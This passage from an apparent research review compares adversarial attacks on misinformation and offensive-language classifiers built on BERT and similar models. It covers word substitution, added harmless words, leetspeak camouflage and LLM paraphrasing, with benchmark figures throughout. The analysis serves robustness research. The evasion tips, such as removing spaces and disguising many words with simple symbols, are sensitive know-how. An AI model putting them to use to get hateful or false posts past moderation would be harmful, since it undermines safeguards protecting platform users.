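The network was a weak classifier, with an F1 of 0.49 on this task compared with 0.64 for BERT. The swap also changes the sentence's logic slightly, because the hysteria counts against the conclusion after "Despite" but supports it after "Given".

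### Greedy, genetic and swarm search

A greedy search can miss two substitutes that work well together but do little separately. Alzantot and colleagues tried to avoid this with Genetic, an attack that imitates natural selection. It starts with 60 versions of a text, each with one word replaced. It then picks pairs of versions as parents, favouring those that come closest to fooling the victim classifier. It builds each child by choosing each word at random from one parent or the other, then replaces one more word. It repeats this for up to 20 generations, stopping early if a version fools the victim.

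Genetic fooled a sentiment classifier on 97% of film reviews, compared with 52% for a greedy version of the same program. This comparison makes genetic search look better than it is, because the greedy version chose words at random instead of ranking them. TextFooler, which is greedy but ranks the words, fooled the same type of network on 99.7% of reviews and changed 5.1% of the words, compared with 14.7% for Genetic.

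SememePSO uses particle-swarm search, which also keeps a group of versions. Each version, or "particle", has a "velocity", its probability of changing further, and the group moves towards the best versions found so far.

Przybyła and colleagues counted how many queries each program sent to the victim per text, averaged over four victims:

| Program | Search | Propaganda (24 words) | Fact-checking (41 words) | Rumours (320 words) | One-sided news (709 words) |
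|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Greedy | 33 | 79 | 311 | 589 |
| TextFooler | Greedy | 62 | 110 | 654 | 793 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Greedy | 76 | 153 | 860 | 910 |
| PWWS | Greedy | 132 | 226 | 1,107 | 2,052 |
| SememePSO | Particle swarm | 100 | 145 | 330 | 309 |
| Genetic | Genetic | 887 | 846 | 2,605 | 1,741 |

Greedy programs need more queries for longer texts because the ranking alone takes about one query per word. Genetic needs many queries even for a single sentence because it scores dozens of versions in each generation. SememePSO appears to need few queries on long texts, but it changed the decision on only 40% of the news articles, compared with 90% for BERT-ATTACK.

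The number of queries also depends on how researchers implement and configure an attack program. In BODEGA, BERT-ATTACK needed more queries than TextFooler on every task. Li and colleagues found the reverse on film reviews, where BERT-ATTACK needed 454 queries, TextFooler 1,134 and Genetic 6,493.

Later work on genetic search shows a similar trade-off. The search in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 84% to 20%, while BAE cut it to 36%. But it changed 21% of the words, compared with BAE's 14%, and used about twice as many queries. On a dataset of news topics, it reduced BERT's accuracy only from 95% to 73%.

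All these programs need the victim classifier's score, which a platform's users rarely see. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes a search that needs only the classifier's decision. It replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the decision changes, then restores as many original words as it can without changing the decision back. A genetic search then improves the remaining substitutions.

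### Adding harmless words

Another approach keeps the original words and adds harmless ones. This can work on a classifier that combines evidence from the whole text, because the added words dilute the evidence from the original ones.

Suppose a simple filter gives each word a suspicion score and averages the scores. In "miracle vaccine cures everything", the words score 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, for an average of 0.65. If someone adds "love", which scores 0, the average falls to 0.52. A second "love" lowers it to 0.43, below a threshold of 0.5, although every suspicious word is still there. Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways, but a word that is common in harmless training examples can still pull the score down.

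In 2018, Gröndahl and others proposed adding the word "love" to hateful posts. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan retested the idea on five classifiers in *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022). Two, NULI and Vradivchev, were built on BERT. The others were Google's Perspective, a simple list of offensive words, and MIDAS, which combines the votes of three neural networks.

Adding "love" to offensive tweets reduced the share caught by 14 percentage points for Vradivchev, 8 for MIDAS and 1 for Perspective. It had no effect on NULI or the word list. Adding harmless words cannot get a post past the list, because one listed word is enough to flag it.

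Adding the harmless word "love" and removing all the spaces lowered detection much more than adding "love" alone, almost entirely because of the missing spaces. The combination lowered detection by 64 points for MIDAS and 38 for Perspective, while removing the spaces alone lowered it by 66 and 34 points.

### Replacing offensive words

Replacing an insult with a synonym often makes it milder, which is a problem for someone who wants to be offensive. Rusert and colleagues therefore looked for substitutes that people might already be using to get past filters. They collected 13 million deleted tweets and removed those that their classifiers labelled offensive. They then retrained a set of word vectors on the remaining 8.5 million, which they expected to include many offensive tweets that software had missed but users or moderators had caught.

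The researchers call the new vectors "context-aware", but the vectors reflect the kind of tweets in the collection, whereas BERT's suggestions depend on the particular sentence. After retraining, the closest word to "despicable" was the misspelling "dispicable", which had been third.

The attack uses one classifier to rank words by removing them and to try the 20 closest substitutes for each. The researchers then tested the finished tweets on the other classifiers, which is more realistic than giving the attacker access to the target classifier's scores. The table shows the average results on two Twitter datasets, OLID and SOLID. The starting figures and drops are shares of offensive tweets caught, and the relative loss is the drop divided by the starting figure.

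| Classifier | OLID: before | Drop (points) | Relative loss | SOLID: before | Drop (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NULI | 61% | 26 | 43% | 96% | 44 | 46% |
| Vradivchev | 69% | 37 | 54% | 93% | 54 | 58% |
| MIDAS | 66% | 29 | 44% | 99% | 43 | 43% |
| Perspective | 68% | 27 | 40% | 97% | 43 | 44% |
| Word list | 54% | 16 | 30% | 82% | 41 | 50% |

The four machine-learning classifiers lost almost the same share of their detections on OLID and SOLID, although the drop in points was much larger on SOLID. This is encouraging evidence that the attack transfers across datasets, but SOLID's creators built it by expanding OLID, so the two are closely related. Rusert and colleagues also trained versions of NULI and MIDAS on moderated Reddit comments, and these lost between 25 and 42 points.

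Retraining the vectors did not strengthen the attack overall on OLID, where the average drop across the five classifiers was about 27 points with the retrained vectors and 28 with ordinary ones. The retrained vectors helped against NULI but did slightly worse against MIDAS, Perspective and the word list. Many of the substitutes from the retrained vectors were misspellings that people had used on Twitter, so the attack is partly character-level camouflage.

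Crowd workers compared 50 altered tweets with the originals. They judged that 31 kept the full meaning, 17 kept part of it and 2 lost it. They found 70% of the altered tweets easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals, which already contained plenty of slang and errors.

### Rephrasing whole sentences

Replacing one word at a time rules out many natural rewordings, such as changing "is resulting in" to "has caused". SCPN, an older program in BODEGA, paraphrases entire texts without querying the victim classifier. It changed 82% of the classifier's decisions on news articles, but its output had almost no characters in common with the originals.

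Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, found a way to make smaller changes. Their program, TREPAT, splits a text into sentences or long phrases and has a language model rephrase each one in several ways. It then compares each rephrasing with the original and breaks it down into separate changes. In their example, a rewritten sentence about food prices yields three:

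- rise of → surge in
- is resulting in → has caused
- discontent → unease

TREPAT applies these changes one at a time and in combination, and after each round it keeps the five versions that lower the victim's score most. This method, called beam search, explores more combinations than a greedy search but fewer than a genetic one. If TREPAT runs out of changes, it gets new rephrasings of the best version so far. A simpler variant submits each rephrasing whole.

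The researchers allowed only 50 queries per text because social media sites reportedly limit users to between 10 and 100 posts a day. The table shows how often each program changed the decision of a classifier built on BERT.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, separate changes | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 35% | 39% | 56% |
| Fact-checking | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| Rumours | 5% | 14% | 17% |
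| One-sided news | 0% | 19% | 30% |

BERT-ATTACK failed on every news article because it used up its 50 queries before it finished ranking the words. TREPAT doesn't need a ranking. Its whole rephrasings were the most successful in all four tasks, but they differed more from the original text. On propaganda, their average similarity in meaning to the original was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for the separate changes.

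Larger language models were not consistently better. The researchers tried six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the smallest did best on rumours and news articles. Of the six prompts they compared, the most successful asked for a change of style. An informal style worked best on news and encyclopedia text, and a formal one on tweets. In both cases the rewording moves a text away from the style of its source, which fits the earlier finding that such classifiers rely partly on style.

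Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best competing program, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they thought TREPAT preserved the meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This shows only that TREPAT did better than the other program. For a statement that Sleipnir, a horse in Norse myth, has eight legs, TREPAT produced "sleipnir has eight hooves!", while BERT-ATTACK changed the number of legs to six.

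The language models also tended to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which would defeat the purpose for someone who wants to post an insult. None of the four tasks involved offensive language. The models were small ones from 2024, so current models would probably write more fluently, but they may be no more likely to keep the insult.

### When a substitute changes the claim

Someone spreading a false claim needs the altered text to still make that claim. Przybyła and colleagues checked this by hand for BERT-ATTACK's successful attacks on the BiLSTM. They took the 20 examples with the highest BODEGA scores in each of the four tasks and judged that 66 of the 80 (82.5%) kept the original meaning.

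That figure includes several kinds of change. Only 23 of the examples were fully synonymous, as when "homes" became "houses". Another 22 had typographic or grammatical oddities, and 6 had small changes in meaning. The remaining 15 had larger changes, but only in a few unimportant sentences of a longer text. In one of these, an article about the Syrian army retaking east Aleppo referred to south Aleppo instead. The researchers counted it as a success because the rest of the article still carried the message.

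How often the meaning survived also varied by task. All 20 propaganda examples kept their meaning, as did 19 of the news articles, but only 15 of the fact-checking examples and 12 of the rumours did. Propaganda often depends on tone, which can survive a change of wording, while a factual claim may depend on one name or number. One fact-checking example counted as a success changed the year of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987, making a true statement false.

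The overall rate is probably higher than it would be for a random sample of successful attacks, because the BODEGA score rewards similarity in meaning. The weak victim classifier may also have raised the rate, since a stronger one might have required more drastic changes.

Tests on film reviews can make word replacement look even better at preserving meaning, because a new word can change the meaning without changing the sentiment. "Horrific acting", for example, is as negative as "terrible acting", even if the two are not quite synonymous. Alzantot and colleagues found that 92.3% of readers' judgments matched the original sentiment. But when the same readers rated how similar the texts were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very different, the average was 2.23, not far from the middle of the scale.

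Names and dates are especially vulnerable to being swapped for different ones because they appear in similar contexts. Singh and colleagues found that the programs they tested replaced "Melbourne" with other Australian cities, and one changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday". They suggest adding software that recognises names so that the search skips them.

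## Does the same camouflage hurt offensive-language and false-news detectors equally?

Unlike most word-level attacks, pyleetspeak disguises every text by the same rules, so it suits a comparison between datasets. In *Camouflage is all you need*, Huertas-García and colleagues used it on offensive tweets and on false news about COVID-19. With the heaviest disguise, BERT's macro-F1 fell by 14% on the tweets and 21% on the news. The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that false-news detectors are more fragile, because they scored much higher on clean text and so had more room to fall.

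### Two kinds of text

The tweets come from OffensEval, a 2019 competition that used the OLID dataset from the previous section. In *SemEval-2019 Task 6*, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) define an offensive tweet as one that contains an insult, a threat or any swearing, even swearing aimed at nobody. Two people labelled each of the 14,100 tweets, and a third settled disagreements.

The task is hard even on clean text. NULI, one of the classifiers that Rusert and colleagues later attacked, placed first among 104 teams with a macro-F1 of 0.829. Huertas-García and colleagues used the same version of BERT and scored 0.778, which would have put them about 24th.

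The false news comes from Constraint, a dataset of 10,700 posts about COVID-19 that Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (2020) collected in *Fighting an Infodemic*. The true posts are tweets from 14 official sources, such as the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The false ones are claims that fact-checkers had rejected, taken from social media, press releases and elsewhere.

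The two classes come from different kinds of writers, so a detector can do well without testing whether a post is true. The official tweets average 32 words, and their most common words include "cases", "tests" and "confirmed". The false posts average 22 words, and their most common words include "trump", "says" and "video". A simple statistical model that weighs words by their frequency reached an F1 of 0.93, close to the 0.97 that Huertas-García and colleagues got from BERT. On OffensEval, the same type of model reached only 0.69.

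### Thirty-one versions of each test set

Huertas-García and colleagues trained three models on clean text, one for each type of language-model architecture: the encoder-only BERT (110 million parameters), the encoder-decoder mBART (610 million) and the decoder-only Pythia-410M (410 million). mBART's developers had trained it to repair deliberately damaged text, which the researchers thought might help it cope with camouflage.

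They then used pyleetspeak to disguise the test posts at three levels of difficulty. The examples show what happened to the word "DENVER" in one tweet:

| Level | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic leetspeak | DĒNVĖR |
| 2 | Intermediate leetspeak, punctuation | )EN;VER |
| 3 | Advanced leetspeak, punctuation, syllable inversion | DēN√ēR |

The higher levels use stranger symbols and add punctuation, but the program's chance of replacing any given letter of the alphabet falls from 80% at level 1 to 50% at levels 2 and 3. The study's description of level 2 also mentions simple word inversions, but the published settings include inversion only at level 3.

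Each level has a light version, which disguises up to 5 keywords per post, and a heavy version, which disguises up to 20. The researchers estimate that these limits amount to about 15% and 65% of the words. The limits are the same for every post, so a short post can have a larger share of its words disguised. Twenty words would be 92% of an average false post in Constraint but 63% of an average true one.

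Finally, the researchers disguised 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the posts. Combining the three levels, two versions and five shares gave them 30 altered test sets, or 31 with the original.

### What the models lost

The table shows how much each model's macro-F1 fell from its score on clean text.

| Model | Dataset | Clean score | Level 1, light | Level 1, heavy | Level 2, light | Level 2, heavy | Level 3, light | Level 3, heavy | Average |
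|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | OffensEval | 0.778 | 2% | 6% | 6% | 13% | 7% | 14% | 8% |
| BERT | Constraint | 0.968 | 4% | 14% | 7% | 17% | 11% | 21% | 12% |
| mBART | OffensEval | 0.744 | 6% | 12% | 7% | 15% | 7% | 14% | 10% |
| mBART | Constraint | 0.957 | 5% | 20% | 7% | 24% | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| Pythia | OffensEval | 0.719 | 7% | 15% | 8% | 16% | 8% | 16% | 12% |
| Pythia | Constraint | 0.938 | 4% | 10% | 8% | 15% | 7% | 16% | 10% |

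Every camouflage setting lowered every score, so the camouflage transfers between these two datasets at least in the sense that it lowers scores on both. mBART had the largest drop, 26% on Constraint, even though it was trained to repair text.

The size of the drops is harder to interpret because the study condenses 30 altered test sets into six figures per model without explaining how. If each figure is an average over the five proportions of camouflaged posts tested, then on average only 52% of the posts were camouflaged, and camouflaging all of them would roughly double the drop. This would affect both datasets in the same way, so it matters less for comparing them.

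The figures also don't measure how many offensive or false posts would get past a filter. When the researchers disguised all the posts in a test set, they included harmless tweets and official health announcements, so some of the lost score may come from harmless posts that the model wrongly flagged. On a real platform, the World Health Organization doesn't disguise its posts, and the people who do disguise theirs mostly expect a filter to flag them.

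For mBART on OffensEval, Huertas-García and colleagues report in their text a maximum drop of 10%, at level 3, and call this the mildest decline of the three models. But their table shows drops of 14% at level 3 and 15% at level 2, and BERT's average drop is smaller than mBART's. These figures come from the February 2024 preprint. A journal version followed in August, according to Consorcio Madroño's *Martin Garcia, Alejandro*, a research portal's page about one of the researchers.

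### More words or stranger symbols?

Disguising more words usually did more damage than using more elaborate disguises. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, basic leetspeak on about 65% of the words lowered the score more than the most elaborate disguise did on about 15% of them. For mBART on Constraint, the drops were 20% and 10%, respectively.

The heavy version disguises about four times as many words as the light one, but it usually reduced detector performance by only two to three times as much. This makes sense if the first few keywords matter most, since pyleetspeak starts with the words closest to the meaning of the whole text.

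Going from level 2 to level 3 changed the drop on OffensEval by no more than one percentage point for any model. On Constraint it increased the drop by up to four points, although Pythia's drop on lightly disguised posts was slightly smaller at level 3. Someone posting by hand would probably evade detection better by disguising a few more words with simple symbols than by looking for exotic ones, though this would also make the post harder to read.

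BERT on OffensEval is the exception to the pattern. Basic leetspeak on many words reduced its performance by 6%, and the elaborate disguise on few words reduced it by 7%. BERT's tokenizer probably explains this. The version tested strips accents, like the one in Le and colleagues' experiments, so "DĒNVĖR" turns back into plain "denver" before it reaches the model and the disguise has no effect. The semicolon in ")EN;VER", however, remains. Accent stripping may also be why light basic leetspeak reduced BERT's performance on OffensEval by only 2%, compared with 6% for mBART and 7% for Pythia.

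### Is false-news detection more fragile?

At the hardest setting, BERT and mBART lost a larger share of their clean score on Constraint than on OffensEval, while Pythia lost 16% on both. These percentages are misleading because a filter that never flags anything still scores above zero by getting the whole harmless class right, and that score differs between the datasets.

The official OffensEval test set has 620 inoffensive tweets and 240 offensive ones. A filter that labels all 860 "not offensive" has a precision of 620/860, or 0.721, and a recall of 1 on the inoffensive class. This gives an F1 of

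2 × 0.721 × 1 / (0.721 + 1) = 0.838

A classifier that labels every post inoffensive has an F1 of 0.838 for the inoffensive class and 0 for the offensive class, so its macro-F1 is the average, 0.419. Zampieri and colleagues list almost the same figure, 0.420, as a baseline for the competition. On the Constraint test set, which has 1,120 true posts and 1,020 false ones, a classifier that labels every post true has a macro-F1 of 0.344.

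Two later results in the study support using these floors. When the researchers retrained the models on camouflaged text, one attempt on each dataset failed completely. The resulting models scored 0.4189 on OffensEval and 0.3436 on Constraint, exactly what a model scores if it always picks the larger class.

The floors differ because the datasets differ in balance. Constraint is balanced, with 52% of its test posts true, but 72% of the tweets in the OffensEval test set are inoffensive. Zampieri and colleagues chose macro-F1 for the OffensEval competition because of this "strong imbalance" between classes. Huertas-García and colleagues nevertheless describe both datasets as balanced.

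The floor makes a considerable difference to the comparison. BERT's score of 0.778 on OffensEval is only 0.359 above the floor, while its 0.968 on Constraint is 0.624 above. A fairer measure of the damage is how much of that distance the camouflage removed. Huertas-García and colleagues don't make this adjustment. The table below is a new calculation from their published scores at level 3, heavy:

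| Model | Dataset | Distance above the floor | Loss of macro-F1 | Share of the distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | OffensEval | 0.359 | 0.109 | 30% |
| BERT | Constraint | 0.624 | 0.203 | 33% |
| mBART | OffensEval | 0.325 | 0.104 | 32% |
| mBART | Constraint | 0.613 | 0.249 | 41% |
| Pythia | OffensEval | 0.300 | 0.115 | 38% |
| Pythia | Constraint | 0.594 | 0.150 | 25% |

BERT's gap between the datasets nearly closes. With only 240 offensive tweets in the test set, chance could easily produce a difference of three points. mBART still lost more on false news, but Pythia lost considerably more on offensive tweets.

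mBART's gap also depends on how many words the program disguised. With light disguise at level 1, mBART lost 14% of the distance on OffensEval and 8% on Constraint, so the offensive-language detector suffered more. With heavy disguise, the false-news detector suffered more at all three levels.

This calculation treats the published drops as percentages of the clean score, the natural reading because the study measures performance "relative to" the original test set and calls the drops percentage reductions. If the drops were points of macro-F1 instead, BERT would have lost 39% of the distance on OffensEval and 34% on Constraint, mBART 43% and 42%, and Pythia 53% and 27%. None of the three models would then have been noticeably weaker on false news.

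The original impression has more support if losses are measured from the score of a classifier that guesses at random, which would be about 0.47 on OffensEval and 0.50 on Constraint. From that baseline, BERT lost 36% on OffensEval and 43% on Constraint, mBART lost 39% and 54%, and Pythia lost 47% and 34%. A filter that flags nothing seems the better baseline, because someone who disguises a post wants it to go unflagged. But the researchers disguised posts of both classes, so some of the new errors may have been false alarms.

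Pythia did worse on offensive tweets with either floor, so these results don't support a general rule that false-news detectors are more fragile. The best evidence for such a rule is mBART's results on heavily disguised posts, but they cover only one model and one pair of datasets.

### Which words the program disguises

The study's outside check, AugLy, points to another reason for caution. AugLy chooses words at random, and with its disguises the drops were similar on the two datasets even without any allowance for the floor:

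| Model | OffensEval | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10% | 9% |
| mBART | 7% | 9% |
| Pythia | 11% | 7% |

The difference between the two programs may come from pyleetspeak's preference for topical words. In Constraint, words such as "cases" and "tests" help separate official announcements from rumours, so pyleetspeak is likely to disguise words that the detector relies on. In OffensEval, the most informative words are often insults and swear words, which may have little to do with the topic. For example, the level 1 version of the tweet about Denver, which reports arrests at a rally, disguised "ANTIFA", "ARRESTED", "DENVER" and "MEDIA", which summarize the tweet well but aren't insults.

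If this explanation is right, pyleetspeak is a better attack on Constraint than on OffensEval. Someone hiding an insult would disguise the insulting words, and the volunteers in Aggarwal and Zesch's experiment were good at picking the words that matter. The OffensEval figures would then understate what a person could achieve by disguising the same number of words. The study doesn't test this. A fair test would require choosing the words in both datasets by their effect on the classifier and disguising the same share of each post.

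Text length may also explain why datasets differ. *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection* argues that character-level attacks work better on short, simple texts. Against one small neural network, its homoglyph attack succeeded on 42% of tweets, which averaged about 13 words, but on only 8% of Instagram threads, which averaged about 590. But the attack also succeeded on 39% of threads from the video service Vine, which averaged more than 400 words. Length therefore can't fully explain even these results, and it probably explains little of the difference between OffensEval and Constraint, since both consist mostly of short posts.

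### One technique at a time

pyleetspeak's levels combine techniques, so they can't show which one does the damage. Level 2 introduces punctuation and a larger set of symbols together, and level 3 adds syllable inversion along with still more symbols.

Abusager and Saquer (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, tested six kinds of alteration separately on 3,000 hateful tweets. They compared ordinary RoBERTa with their own version, RoBERTa-OTA, which adds a small network of information about five categories of hate speech. The table shows how many F1 points ordinary RoBERTa lost from its score of 97.5 on unaltered tweets. They tested changes to characters at 5%, 10% and 15%, and the other alterations at 10%, 20% and 30%.

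| Alteration | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted characters | 4.9 | 12.0 | 21.3 |
| Substituted characters | 5.2 | 11.2 | 18.5 |
| Inserted characters | 4.1 | 9.6 | 16.3 |
| Deleted words | 3.3 | 6.2 | 10.4 |
| Abbreviations | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Slang | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Inserting characters did far more harm than using abbreviations or slang, and deleting characters did the most harm. RoBERTa-OTA lost less than ordinary RoBERTa when the researchers inserted characters (12.7 points at the highest setting), but it lost about the same when they deleted words (10.8 points).

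Deleting 15% of the characters did twice as much harm as deleting 30% of the words. Character deletions can affect more words, even at the lower rate. If each letter has a 15% chance of being deleted, about 56% of five-letter words lose at least one letter (1 − 0.85⁵).

The same arithmetic allows a rough comparison between damaging words and removing them. Deleting 5% of the characters damages about 23% of five-letter words, and it lowered RoBERTa's score by 4.9 points. Removing 20% of the words lowered it by 6.2. Deleting 10% of the characters damages about 41% of five-letter words and lowered the score by 12.0 points, compared with 10.4 for removing 30% of the words. A misspelled word therefore seems to be little more useful to RoBERTa than a missing one.

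The slang result is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the program probably found hardly any words it could replace. The scores were identical at all three settings, and accuracy differed from that on clean text by the equivalent of one tweet in 3,000. If the program had replaced three times as many words at the highest setting as at the lowest, at least a few more decisions should have changed. The scores for abbreviations were also identical at the middle and highest settings. The slang test is therefore little help in predicting what happens when someone deliberately swaps an insult for a slang term the classifier has never encountered.

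Without camouflage, RoBERTa scored 97.5 on these 3,000 tweets but only 95.0 in the paper's main test, a difference too large to be chance. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the sample may have included tweets from the training data, which a model tends to classify more easily.

The character changes imitate accidental noise, so they fall on important and unimportant words alike. The task also differs from ordinary moderation, because every tweet in the dataset is hateful and the model only classifies each one by its target: age, ethnicity, gender, religion or something else. If a misspelling makes the model label an attack on a religion as an attack on an ethnic group, that counts as an error, although a filter that blocks all hate speech would have blocked the tweet either way.

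## Which attacks keep working when the dataset changes?

BODEGA, a testing framework from Przybyła and colleagues, runs eight attack programs against four classifiers on four kinds of text. BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words with BERT's suggestions, changed more than 60% of the classifiers' decisions on every kind of text. Some other programs did well on one kind and badly on another.

Because each program searches afresh for every text, these results show whether its search method transfers, but not whether a particular substitution would.

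### Four kinds of non-credible text

| Task | Text | Average length | What counts as non-credible | Share non-credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided news | Whole article | 709 words | The outlet is strongly partisan | 50% |
| Propaganda | Single sentence | 24 words | The sentence uses one of 14 propaganda techniques | 29% |
| Fact-checking | Claim plus evidence from Wikipedia | 41 words | The evidence refutes the claim | 51% |
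| Rumours | Twitter thread with replies | 320 words | The first post has no reliable source | 33% |

The programs attack about 400 texts per task. In the news task, each article's label comes from journalists' rating of its outlet. The rumour classifiers were trained on threads about five events, including the Boston Marathon bombing, and the attacks use threads about a sixth, the Charlie Hebdo shooting.

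A program may change any part of the text, including other people's replies and the Wikipedia evidence. Przybyła and colleagues argue that a determined attacker could change these too, by replying from anonymous accounts or editing Wikipedia. But most people who post a false claim control only the claim itself.

### Scoring an attack

The BODEGA score of an altered text is the product of three numbers:

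score = decision changed × similarity in meaning × similarity in characters

The first is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 if it didn't. The second comes from BLEURT, a model for comparing machine translations with reference translations. The third is the character score from the first section. An unsuccessful attack scores 0 however good its wording is.

The sentence that begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" has 131 characters. Changing "Despite" to "Given" takes six single-character edits, so the character score is 1 − 6/131, or 0.95. If BLEURT rated the similarity in meaning at 0.80 (an invented figure), the BODEGA score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

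A dataset's score is the average over all its texts. On news, BERT-ATTACK scored 0.56 and DeepWordBug, which misspells words, scored 0.25. BERT-ATTACK changed 90% of decisions, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.63. DeepWordBug changed 33%, but its successful texts scored 0.78 for similarity in meaning and differed from the originals in fewer than 1% of their characters.

### A stable rank and a stable effect

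The next table gives the confusion rates, averaged over the four victims. The last column is the gap between a program's best and worst task, in percentage points.

| Attack | One-sided news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 90% | 72% | 83% | 62% | 28 |
| Genetic | 81% | 84% | 77% | 53% | 31 |
| PWWS | 79% | 74% | 69% | 46% | 33 |
| TextFooler | 77% | 72% | 70% | 46% | 31 |
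| SCPN | 82% | 54% | 66% | 41% | 41 |
| SememePSO | 40% | 68% | 65% | 26% | 42 |
| BAE | 60% | 21% | 53% | 24% | 39 |
| DeepWordBug | 33% | 26% | 31% | 19% | 14 |

An attack can keep its rank when the dataset changes but become less effective. The eight programs rank in the same order on fact-checking and rumours, apart from a tie between PWWS and TextFooler, but every program did 12 to 39 points worse on rumours. The ranking therefore gives some guidance on which program to use to test a new filter, but another dataset's percentages can't be used to work out how many disguised posts will get past that filter.

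The success of BAE and SememePSO varied most across datasets in relative terms. BAE was almost three times as successful on news as on propaganda, and SememePSO was 2.6 times as successful on propaganda as on rumours. SCPN's success varied by a similar number of points, but it rewrites texts so drastically that its BODEGA score never exceeded 0.11.

DeepWordBug looks like the steadiest program, but averaging hides a lot. Fact-checking was its best task against BERT, where it changed 53% of decisions, and its worst against the larger of two Gemma models, where it changed 6%. (Przybyła and colleagues' text says that DeepWordBug works in 25% of cases on news and 26% on fact-checking. Those are its BODEGA scores, and the confusion rates in their table are 33% and 31%.)

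### Why the text matters

News articles are easy to attack if the program can make enough queries to the classifier. An article has hundreds of words the program can try replacing, and it tends to repeat its message, so a few odd substitutions do little harm to the whole. BERT-ATTACK changed 96% of BERT's decisions on news with unlimited queries, but none when Przybyła and colleagues limited it to 50 queries in their TREPAT experiments.

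One version of BERT-ATTACK picks words at random, which saves the queries normally spent on ranking them. With 50 queries, it changed 11% of decisions on news. On the much shorter fact-checking texts, where ranking takes fewer queries, random choice reduced the success rate from 31% to 17%. The best attack for a dataset therefore depends partly on how many queries the attacker gets.

In a propaganda sentence, one changed word is about 4% of the text, so edits are easier to notice. BERT-ATTACK's successful texts had an average character similarity of 0.91 on propaganda and 0.97 on news. But a short sentence has fewer word combinations to search, which helps Genetic and SememePSO. SememePSO changed about two-thirds of classifier decisions on the two tasks with short texts and at most 40% on the two with long texts.

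Rumour threads are also long, yet they had the lowest rates for every program except BAE. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread contains some evidence of whether the news is credible, so a program has to alter many posts. Twitter language may also hinder programs such as BERT-ATTACK, whose suggestions come from a model trained on more polished writing.

Fact-checking texts are short, and the verdict can depend on a single word. Some successful edits were trivial, such as BERT-ATTACK replacing a comma in the evidence with a question mark. Of the 20 fact-checking examples that the researchers examined by hand, 8 had only typographical changes like this, and others had a changed name or number.

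### Counting only the texts a filter had caught

The confusion rates above include attacks that nobody trying to evade a filter would make. A program gets credit for making a credible thread look like a rumour, and for changing a decision that was already wrong. Przybyła and colleagues also report targeted attacks, which leave these cases out. Averaging their results over the four victims gives a rather different picture:

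| Attack | One-sided news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 85% | 84% | 76% | 89% |
| Genetic | 74% | 87% | 65% | 90% |
| PWWS | 73% | 77% | 48% | 87% |
| TextFooler | 76% | 76% | 51% | 86% |
| SCPN | 89% | 84% | 99% | 92% |
| SememePSO | 30% | 66% | 43% | 59% |
| BAE | 48% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| DeepWordBug | 27% | 51% | 26% | 53% |

Rumours are now the easiest task for six of the eight programs. The threads are as long as before, so the spread of evidence over many posts can't be the main reason that rumours looked so hard.

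Class balance is a likelier explanation. About two-thirds of the rumour threads and 71% of the propaganda sentences are credible, and a classifier trained on such data tends to favour the credible class. It should therefore be easier to get a flagged text classified as credible than the reverse. The classes are roughly equal in the news and fact-checking tasks, where every program except SCPN did worse when it attacked only the texts the classifier had caught.

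BERT-ATTACK arguably transfers best across datasets in these results. It got at least three-quarters of the caught texts past the classifiers in every task, and its success rate varied by only 13 points between tasks. SCPN was about as consistent, but its texts are useless as disguises. DeepWordBug, which had seemed consistent, was about twice as successful on propaganda and rumours as on the other two tasks.

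Small differences in this table mean little because the attack sets contain only 123 propaganda sentences and 136 rumours, some of which the classifiers had already missed.

### A fifth dataset

In 2024 a public competition added a fifth dataset to BODEGA's four. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a collection of COVID-19 tweets, where the non-credible ones support a known false claim. It is much smaller than the others, with 1,130 tweets for training and 595 to attack.

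One of the competing teams ran all eight BODEGA programs on the new tweets. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, report these results for two victims, BERT and the small BiLSTM network:

| Attack | Decisions changed, BERT | Decisions changed, BiLSTM | BODEGA score, BERT | BODEGA score, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 82% | 92% | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| SCPN | 82% | 83% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
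| BERT-ATTACK | 74% | 85% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| TextFooler | 72% | 85% | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| PWWS | 64% | 84% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| SememePSO | 47% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| DeepWordBug | 39% | 48% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| BAE | 30% | 42% | 0.16 | 0.24 |

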